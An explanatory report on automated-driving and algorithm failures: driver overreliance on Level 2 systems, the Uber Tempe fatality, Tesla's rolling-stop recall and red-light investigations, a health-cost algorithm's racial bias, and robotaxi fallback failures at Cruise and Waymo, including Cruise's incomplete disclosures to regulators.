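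McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed studies of partly automated driving and described "underload", a state in which the task demands so little that drivers respond more slowly to threats. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* measured electrical responses in drivers' brains and found that attention dropped soon after automated driving began, so boredom on a long journey only partly explains the loss of attention. Attention fell again after prolonged driving, whether or not the car was automated.

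Rarity also makes hazards harder to notice. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people briefly viewed road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. A driver whose car has handled thousands of miles without trouble expects hazards even less often, but a driver who watches the road continuously also has longer to notice them.

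*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment that separates seeing a hazard from acting on it. Forty-eight regular drivers wore eye-tracking glasses. Each made four drives of about nine minutes through a town at 30 mph, with and without hands-off automation, by day and after dark. The researchers told them that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard. About once a minute, a pedestrian or an oncoming car approached the driver's path. It became a real hazard in half of these events and stopped in the other half.

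With the real hazards, drivers looked at the pedestrian or car equally early in both modes, but acted later when the automation was on. The table gives the estimated average time of the first braking or steering, where zero is the moment the hazard developed and a minus sign means the driver acted beforehand:

| Hazard | Driving manually | Automation on | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 s | 0.39 s | 0.97 s |
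| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s | 0.66 s | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across | −1.64 s | −0.59 s | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car travels 13 m during a delay of 0.97 seconds. Part of the delay may come from drivers having to move their hands and feet back to the controls. Drivers may also have waited to see whether they needed to take over. With the automation on, they were less likely to react at all to pedestrians who stopped at the kerb.

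This was also an easy test of supervision because the drives were short, hazards were frequent, and the drivers knew that the car would not help them. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier 40-minute experiment by Greenlee and others in which drivers pressed a button when they noticed a hazard. Overall performance did not differ significantly between manual and Level 2 driving, but it declined more over the drive with Level 2, as drivers became worse at telling hazardous events from harmless ones. Neither experiment reproduces months of trouble-free commuting followed by one failure.

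On real roads, experience with a car can teach drivers to trust it. The NTSB describes how they learn which situations the system handles well, such as a straight road with little traffic, and stop watching closely there. Trusting an automated system so much that one stops checking it is called overreliance. The San Antonio driver had bought his Ford new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and understood its limits. Victor and others found in 2018 that some drivers may even see a hazard and expect the car to deal with it.

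Better automation can make drivers less attentive, because a system that fails less often gives them fewer reminders to pay attention. Reagan and others (2025), whom the NTSB cites, found that drivers did considerably more unrelated activities with a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same maker.

### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. Ordinary motorists have no training in supervising automation, but the person behind the wheel was an Uber employee whose job was to supervise the system.

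According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph. At that speed, the car was roughly 110 m away and needed about 30 m to stop. The software kept tracking her but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what Uber had designed the system's braking to handle. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, and relied on the operator to intervene.

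The operator was looking down towards her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an established test route. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, impairment and lack of experience or knowledge of the system as factors. It called the operator's prolonged distraction, which training and a job description had not prevented, "a typical effect of automation complacency", another term for overreliance.

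Uber had also removed a check on the operator. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, it had cut the crew of each test car from two to one, while some competitors used two. A camera in the car recorded where the operator looked, which helped investigators afterwards but did not keep her watching the road. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. As contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona.

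### Driver misuse or design defect

Car makers make the driver responsible for supervision. Ford tells owners in its manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times. According to NHTSA, Tesla classes Autopilot as a Level 2 system under the driver's direct supervision. In its recall filing, Tesla described the problem as driver misuse that the car's controls might not prevent, which concedes that the controls have a part in preventing it.

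There is good evidence for the makers' view. In both Ford crashes, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, and another driver had swerved around the same stopped vehicle seconds earlier. The Philadelphia driver had also been drinking and was well over the speed limit. From a hospital test three and a half hours after the crash, the NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. A later blood sample contained THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, but it could not show when she had used cannabis or how much it affected her.

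NHTSA argued that drivers' misuse of Autopilot was foreseeable and that Tesla's design encouraged it. Autopilot was easy to turn on, steered decisively, and resisted when the driver tried to adjust the steering. Overcoming that resistance switched the automatic steering off, whereas other makers' systems paused and then resumed by themselves. The name "Autopilot" also suggested that the driver was not in control. Despite these features, Tesla's checks on driver attention were weak. NHTSA concluded that the combination left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and called Tesla an outlier in the industry.

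The evidence suggests that a system's design affects how drivers behave, and that carelessness is not the whole explanation. In a 2024 survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, which the NTSB cites, the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three makers. Different makers may attract different buyers, so the survey alone is not conclusive. The comparison by Reagan and others is less open to that objection, because both systems came from the same maker. Some Tesla drivers also crashed while satisfying the car's attention checks, so they were not evading a safeguard that otherwise worked.

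NHTSA has weaker evidence on how many crashes a better design would have prevented. Without reliable crash rates, it could not show that Tesla's weak checks led to more crashes per mile than other makers' systems. Ford used a camera and restricted hands-free driving to approved motorways, both improvements on Tesla's earlier approach, and two of its drivers still stopped supervising. A camera alone is therefore not enough, but that is not a reason for using a weaker check. A crash can also involve both a defect in the car and a fault by the driver. The NTSB found both in Tempe, and in Philadelphia it listed Ford's failure to integrate speed control with BlueCruise as a contributing factor.

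The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was speeding, and the defect argument applies better to the speeding. BlueCruise did not cause her to drink, and she would have been dangerous in any car. The NTSB's remedy is alcohol detection in all new vehicles, with or without automation. But the car itself was holding the speed. Ford offered a form of cruise control that reads speed limit signs, but BlueCruise did not require it, and the NTSB inferred that it was off. Even if it had been on, the car could still have entered the 45 mph work zone at 65, because Ford allowed drivers to set it up to 20 mph above the limit. At 45 mph, the driver would have had a clear view of the stopped car for nearly 8 seconds instead of 5, if no other traffic had been in the way.

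## Rolling stops and other systems that worked as designed

In October 2020, Tesla gave some of its cars a function that let them pass stop signs without stopping. The cars did this because Tesla had programmed them to, not because they misread the signs. In early 2022, the company removed the function from 53,822 vehicles, although it knew of no related collisions.

This was a specification failure, in which a system follows its instructions but the instructions are wrong. The wrong instruction can be a rule that engineers write, as at Tesla, or a proxy target, as in a US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' future costs instead of their illness.

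### A rule with seven conditions

Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system that steers on city streets, included a function Tesla called "rolling stop." It worked only at all-way stops, where traffic from every direction faces a stop sign. Tesla's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists seven conditions that all had to hold before the car could cross the junction at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Otherwise, the car would stop completely.

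| Condition | What it depends on | Possible result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The settings allow rolling stops | A stored setting | The car rolls against the driver's wishes |
| The junction is an all-way stop | Perception or a map | The car rolls in front of traffic that has no stop sign |
| The car is travelling below 5.6 mph | The car's own speed reading | The car rolls slightly too fast |
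| The car detects no relevant moving cars nearby | Perception | The car rolls while another car approaches |
| The car detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby | Perception | The car rolls while someone is crossing |
| Visibility is sufficient | Perception | The car rolls without a proper view of the junction |
| Every road into the junction has a limit of 30 mph or less | Perception or a map | Crossing traffic is faster than the rule allows for |

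Tesla did not report how the car identified all-way stops or speed limits. The car could have used its cameras, a map or both.

The car stopped by default, which protects against many errors. A false alarm only caused an unnecessary full stop, but a missed detection could let the car roll. The rule required the car to detect nobody, so a crossing counted as empty if the software missed a pedestrian there. The visibility check could help when something blocked the view, but not when the software failed to recognise a person in plain sight. The rule's reference to "moving" cars may have left another gap, because a car waiting at its own stop line is stationary until it sets off. Tesla did not explain how the software treated such cars.

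Suppose a car approaches 10,000 all-way stops where all the other conditions for a rolling stop hold. A pedestrian is near 500 of them, and the software misses 1% of those pedestrians (the numbers are invented). The car then rolls through 9,505 stops, 5 of them with a pedestrian nearby. Perfect detection would remove those 5 cases, but the car would still roll through the other 9,500 because it is programmed to do so.

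Each of those 9,500 would also be a traffic violation. US state laws generally require a complete stop at a stop sign, even when the junction is empty. Many drivers only slow to a crawl when the road looks clear, and Tesla's rule resembled that habit, though the company did not give it as the reason. A police officer may overlook one driver's rolling stop, but a company that programs the behaviour repeats the violation in every car whose settings allow it.

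### The case for rolling stops and the case against

The function had some sensible limits. At 5.6 mph a car covers 2.5 m a second, and under firm braking (7 m/s²) it stops in less than half a metre. Slow roads, a good view and no detected traffic reduce the risk further. A full stop can also be risky, since a driver behind who expects the car to keep rolling may run into it. Tesla did not argue this in its filing, but it reported that after 15 months it knew of no warranty claims, crashes or injuries related to the function.

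That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because Tesla did not report how many rolling stops the cars had made. If a fleet makes N rolling stops without a collision, one can be 95% confident only that the true collision rate is below about 3 in N. For a million stops, that limit is about three per million. Tesla may also never have heard about minor bumps.

The supervising driver had little chance to correct a mistake. Tesla entered "None" in the recall form's field for warnings. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels another 3.8 m, roughly the width of a traffic lane, before braking. The driver was also responsible for any traffic violation, even though Tesla had written the rule that let the car roll through stop signs.

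Any one rolling stop probably posed little danger. But a full stop gives the car and the driver time to check the junction again, which helps most when the first check missed someone. The function removed that second check precisely when the software had detected nothing.

Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function and decided on the recall on 20 January. Tesla wrote in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, a page for owners, that it had acted "proactively". The dates suggest that NHTSA's questions prompted the decision, but Tesla did not record what the agency said at the meetings.

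Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, as expected for a defect that was part of the design. This also made the repair simple. Tesla switched the function off in a software update, without needing better cameras or more training data.

### Later violations with less certain causes

In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles that had Full Self-Driving Beta or were about to receive it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the company described four situations in which the system might break local traffic laws or customs before the driver intervened:

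- It might drive through certain junctions on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been yellow for some time.
- It might not wait properly at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was there. Tesla's phrase was "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position".
- It might not adjust its speed properly where the limit changed.
- It might leave a turn-only lane and carry straight on.

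NHTSA had asked for this recall on 25 January. Tesla agreed on 7 February "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", and called the circumstances rare. The agency, however, announced that the software "may cause crashes" (Fortune, 2023). In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla nevertheless stated that it had decided a safety defect existed, which is the standard wording for such letters.

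The stop-sign problem sounds like the rolling stop, but Tesla gave no cause for it or for the other three problems. The company may have written a rule that set too short a wait. A model trained on recordings of human drivers could also have learned to make short stops without anyone writing a rule. Or the car's software may have miscalculated the car's movement or the position of the stop line.

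Tesla wrote that the car set its speed from the signs it detected, an offset the driver had chosen, or both. The car could therefore exceed the limit because it misread a sign, which is a perception error, or because it followed the driver's instruction, much like the Ford cruise control that drivers could set up to 20 mph above the limit. Tesla did not specify how often either happened.

NHTSA's next investigation, PE25012, opened on 7 October 2025 and covers more dangerous traffic violations by Teslas with Full Self-Driving engaged. In six reported crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of the crashes caused injuries. Other Teslas allegedly crossed into oncoming lanes or tried to turn onto a road past wrong-way signs. NHTSA is examining whether such manoeuvres happen too suddenly for the driver to intervene.

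| | Rolling-stop recall | Full Self-Driving recall | Traffic-violation investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2022 | February 2023 | Opened October 2025 |
| Vehicles | 53,822 | 362,758 | About 2.88 million |
| Reports when filed or opened | No known collisions | 18 warranty claims that may be related; no known injuries or deaths | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries |
| Cause | A written rule | Not reported | Not established |

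Some evidence from the red-light cases suggests that the car perceived the signals incorrectly. Owners complained that it failed to detect the signal correctly or displayed the wrong colour. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla later took action. A fault that recurs in one place may be caused by an unusual signal layout or an error in the map. But in at least some of the crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven off against the red light. It could have misread the signal, or read it correctly and made a bad decision.

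By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, and it asked Tesla about this in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The agency told Tesla to provide a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It asked how the system had classified the signals and lane markings, whether it had classified them correctly, whether its perception conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do next. The answers would show whether a car had registered a green light or had registered a red one and gone anyway.

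Tesla issued a software update in the week the investigation became public (Carrier Management, 2025), but the timing alone does not show that the update addressed these violations. When Electrek reported in about March 2026 that NHTSA had upgraded a separate investigation into Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, this one was still open. It was apparently still open that October, when UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned it without reporting an outcome. NHTSA had only begun to evaluate that petition, which concerns Tesla's driverless taxis, and had made no finding.

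A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed Stephen Field, aged 82. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, according to *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026), but it is not clear whether this was Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. If the system was built to respond to stop signs, it malfunctioned; otherwise, it may have worked as designed while the driver expected more of it.

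One way to sort these cases is by whether the behaviour would continue if the system perceived everything correctly. The rolling stop would continue. Nobody outside Tesla can yet tell whether the running of red lights would, and the repair depends on the answer. More training examples of unusual traffic signals might fix a perception error, but they would not change a rule that lets the car go. A learned behaviour may need different training examples or a written rule that overrides it. Applying an update without finding the cause is risky. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA had to ask what was causing further incidents after Waymo's update for robotaxis that passed stopped school buses.

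### Predicting cost instead of illness

A wrong target is harder to notice than a wrong rule, because a model that predicts its target well looks successful. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model with this problem. Companies usually keep such models secret, but the researchers had its inputs, target and predictions, along with the patients' later health records.

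US health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used one year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

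The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. Doctors of other patients above the 55th percentile received their patients' scores and some background data, and considered whether the programme would help.

The researchers followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. They compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If a score means the same thing for both groups, then

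E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where R is the risk score, Y is an outcome and E is the average. In words, patients with equal scores should on average have equal outcomes, whatever their race. The result depended on which outcome the researchers put in place of Y.

Judged on cost, the algorithm was accurate and fair, because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have nearly equal costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

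Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The two results are linked because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible reasons, including poor transport, demands from work and childcare, lower trust in doctors and discrimination, but their data did not show how much each contributed. Whatever the reason, lower past spending led the algorithm to predict lower future spending, and so to give a lower score.

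The researchers estimated the effect by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Greater accuracy would not have solved this problem. A perfect cost model would reproduce the difference in spending exactly, and more claims data would only bring the model closer to doing so. Routine evaluation could not reveal the problem either, because it also focused on cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Managers can make a similar mistake when they set targets for staff, and Zillow may have done so with its targets for buying homes.

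Total cost is a doubtful target even for a hospital that cares only about its budget, although there were good reasons for choosing it. The programmes exist partly to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and sicker people cost more on average. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and that they increase some other spending, such as on primary care. The cost of emergency visits and hospital stays would be a better target, because the programmes might prevent some of them.

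### What happened when the target changed

The researchers then trained three models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. They tested them on the third of the data that they had kept out of training. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of emergency and hospital costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
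|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Emergency and hospital costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to predict. The illness model captured less of the total cost than the cost model did, but it captured almost as much of the emergency and hospital costs and nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Changing the target therefore involved a trade-off, and someone still has to decide what the programme is for.

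Doctors did little to correct the algorithm. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%. The researchers credit doctors with a small improvement, but in their own test the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

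The researchers then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same bias. After accounting for risk score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

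This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias, because nothing else about the model changed. It is weaker evidence that patients benefited, because the 84% refers to one measure of bias in the manufacturer's data and the experiment did not test whether anyone's health improved. When the study appeared, the manufacturer and the researchers were still developing better health targets, which they hoped to include in a future version of the algorithm.

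## Driverless cars at closed roads, floods, power cuts and crash scenes

A driverless system has to deal with every scene it meets, because nobody in the car can take over. When the software cannot work out what is happening, the car usually stops, pulls over or sends a request to a remote worker. Each response is safe in some scenes and harmful in others. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Two years later in the same city, robotaxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, blocked streets while they waited at dark traffic lights for remote workers.

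### How a driverless car chooses what to do

The software detects objects around the car and classifies them, for example as pedestrians, cars or cones. It tracks each object and predicts where it will go. A planner then chooses a path and speed using these predictions, a detailed map and the traffic rules. If the planner finds no acceptable path, the car falls back on a simpler action, such as stopping.

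Engineers call the state the car should then reach a "minimal risk condition", a slightly misleading name. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that SAE's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so another option may be safer.

Waymo's remote workers see live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. They may recognise a scene the software does not, but this helps only if the connection works, someone is free to answer and the car waits for the answer.

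| Response | A scene where it helps | A scene where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Someone may be under the car | A power cut, when stopped cars block junctions |
| Pull over | A sensor fails on a busy street | Someone may be under the car |
| Slow down and carry on | A shallow puddle | Deep flood water |
| Wait for a remote worker | An odd scene on a quiet street | Hundreds of cars need the same few workers |

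A driverless car needs a fallback mostly when it does not understand the scene, but it has to understand the scene to choose the right one. Designers therefore have to pick a default, and complaints about one default can push them towards another. Koopman suggests that criticism of stalled robotaxis may have led Cruise to favour moving its cars out of the way.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

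At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent later reviewed the crash for Cruise. Koopman combined their findings into one timeline, measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

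- **7.9 to 5.3 seconds before impact:** the woman crossed the Cruise car's lane. The software predicted that she would be clear in time, and the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph.
- **4.8 seconds:** the paths that the software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that possibility. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.
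- **2.9 seconds:** the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking first.
- **2.0 seconds:** the Cruise software lost track of her, and from then on it detected her only intermittently.
- **0.78 seconds:** she entered the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead. The car was travelling at 18.4 mph.
- **0.25 seconds:** the software commanded braking and steering.
- **Impact:** the car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.
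- **1.78 seconds after impact:** the car stopped.
- **1.83 seconds:** it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.
- **8.8 seconds:** it stopped for good, with the woman still largely underneath.

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. At 18.4 mph, firm braking (7 m/s²) stops a car in 4.8 m, which leaves about 0.2 seconds to react. No human driver reacts that fast, but a driver could have slowed down earlier, since the Nissan had hit her in full view two seconds before. Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" to describe expecting the software to track her through such a crash. Koopman replies that a robotaxi must respond reasonably to other people's mistakes. The Cruise car sped up, although,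 as Koopman also points out, California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

The dragging is harder to excuse. According to Carrier Management, Exponent traced it to three errors: the software did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. It classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over. The woman was so close that the car's body hid much of her from its lidar (laser) sensors. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The car stopped because the software registered a wheel slipping against her legs. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

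Remote contractors in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over, having waited only a twentieth of a second. The fault therefore lay first in perception and then in planning, since Cruise let the car move after a collision without anyone's confirmation. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely.

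Exponent found no hardware or software failure, which suggests that the car worked as Cruise had built it to. It also conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on. Cruise commissioned both reviews, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they present the company as favorably as possible.

### What Cruise told regulators, and when

At 3:45 the next morning, someone wrote on Cruise's internal chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, more than 100 employees knew this before the company met regulators that day. The regulators included NHTSA and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.

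| Date in 2023 | Audience | What Cruise provided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, and a discussion of the dragging |
| 3 October | NHTSA and the DMV, in separate meetings | The full video, or an attempt to play it; no spoken mention of the dragging |
| 3 October | Journalists | A video that ended before or at the Cruise car's impact |
| 3 and 11 October | NHTSA, in written reports | No mention of the dragging |
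| 13 to 16 October | The DMV | The full video |
| 2 November | NHTSA, in a written report | An account of the dragging, with a recall of 950 vehicles |

Cruise's managers planned to let the "video speak for itself" and expected officials to ask questions. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. The DMV says Cruise showed it only part of the crash and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees say NHTSA received the full video within hours of its meeting.

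According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The firm blamed the omissions partly on Cruise leaders' fixation on correcting news reports that its car had hit the woman before the Nissan did. But the firm interviewed no regulators, and a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV saw.

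The written reports are clearer evidence, because bad connections cannot explain their omissions. A paralegal drafted the first report, and Koopman notes that a senior lawyer and the communications director approved a draft narrative that omitted the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of the non-disclosure. Cruise then halted its operations, its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

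### The disputed collision in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. Waymo claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the child significantly harder.

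That is plausible, assuming a human driver started at the same speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.7 seconds and 3.6 m of firm braking. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 11 m at 17 mph before braking.

But a careful driver might have passed a double-parked SUV near a school more slowly. Braking removes the same amount from the square of the speed over a given distance, so a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph could have stopped completely from

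√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph.

With the same braking, a car travelling 1 mph slower would have stopped at about the point where this car hit the child. The dispute is therefore as much about the speed the planner set before the child appeared as about how fast the car reacted.

NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. In November 2026 The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* mentioned the investigations but reported no findings. Until the agencies publish their findings, there is no independent account of what the car perceived, and nobody has established a fault in the car.

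### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopped before junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and of others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a blackout. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first, a precaution Waymo had adopted when its service was new. During the blackout, so many cars did this at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

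Suppose that 20 remote workers each answer a request in 30 seconds, and so handle 40 a minute between them. If a power cut raises requests from 10 to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes seven and a half minutes to reach a worker. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's account did not include the number of requests or workers, or how long the cars waited.

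If Waymo's explanation is right, the cars' perception system recognised the dark signals, and the failure came from a planning rule that sent too many requests for remote help and from too little capacity to answer them. A poor mobile connection could have added to the delays, but Waymo did not mention one.

Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves. It then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions without working traffic lights "more decisively". If the cars send fewer confirmation requests as a result, fewer should be left waiting, but remote workers will also have fewer chances to catch a wrong decision. In California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when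 thousands of robotaxis might block the roads.

### Flood water and a police officer out of sight

Waymo filed four recalls in 2026 over floods, closed roads and police directing traffic:

| Scene | Filed | Vehicles | Events reported | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | May | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when cars drive; permanent fix in development at filing |
| Freeway construction zones | June | 3,871 | 13 | Software update, complete by 29 June |
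| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway trips; permanent fix in development |
| Police directing traffic | 19 November | 4,488 | 1 | Software update, complete by 6 November |

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The fault was in the car's planning rather than its perception. Waymo did not explain why the car continued, but the risk of a rear-end collision from stopping on a fast road may have been a factor.

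The same day, Waymo changed its maps and added weather restrictions to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain (the conditions they are allowed to drive in) without changing how they respond to water. The restrictions may not have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

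The police case followed a crash on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises Waymo's filing. The car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into the path of a vehicle that had been behind a large obstruction.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's crash report to NHTSA on what was probably the same event. Waymo gave the location as Austin, Texas, and reported that the car was travelling at 8 mph and that there were no injuries. It wrote that the car had stopped and then gone ahead once cross traffic cleared, but did not mention that an officer had told it to stop. It also recorded that the car was within its operational design domain.

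The car detected the officer and followed the instruction, but treated it as over once the officer was out of view. This was a fault in how the software carries information from perception into planning. Cruise's software had a similar weakness when it lost track of a woman whom another car had just hit a few feet away. However, a car that remembers an instruction until it is released may block the junction if the officer has left.

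### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Just before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at the company, said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways and that collisions there are more severe (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past closure signs on entry ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blamed a failure to recognise the construction zones, a planner that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It did not specify how many cars had each problem. Maps may also have contributed in Phoenix,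 because an up-to-date record of planned closures could have kept the cars off the ramps even if they missed the signs.

Passenger Elliot Slade described a similar incident that May in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He said the car sped up among construction signs and lights and police chased it.

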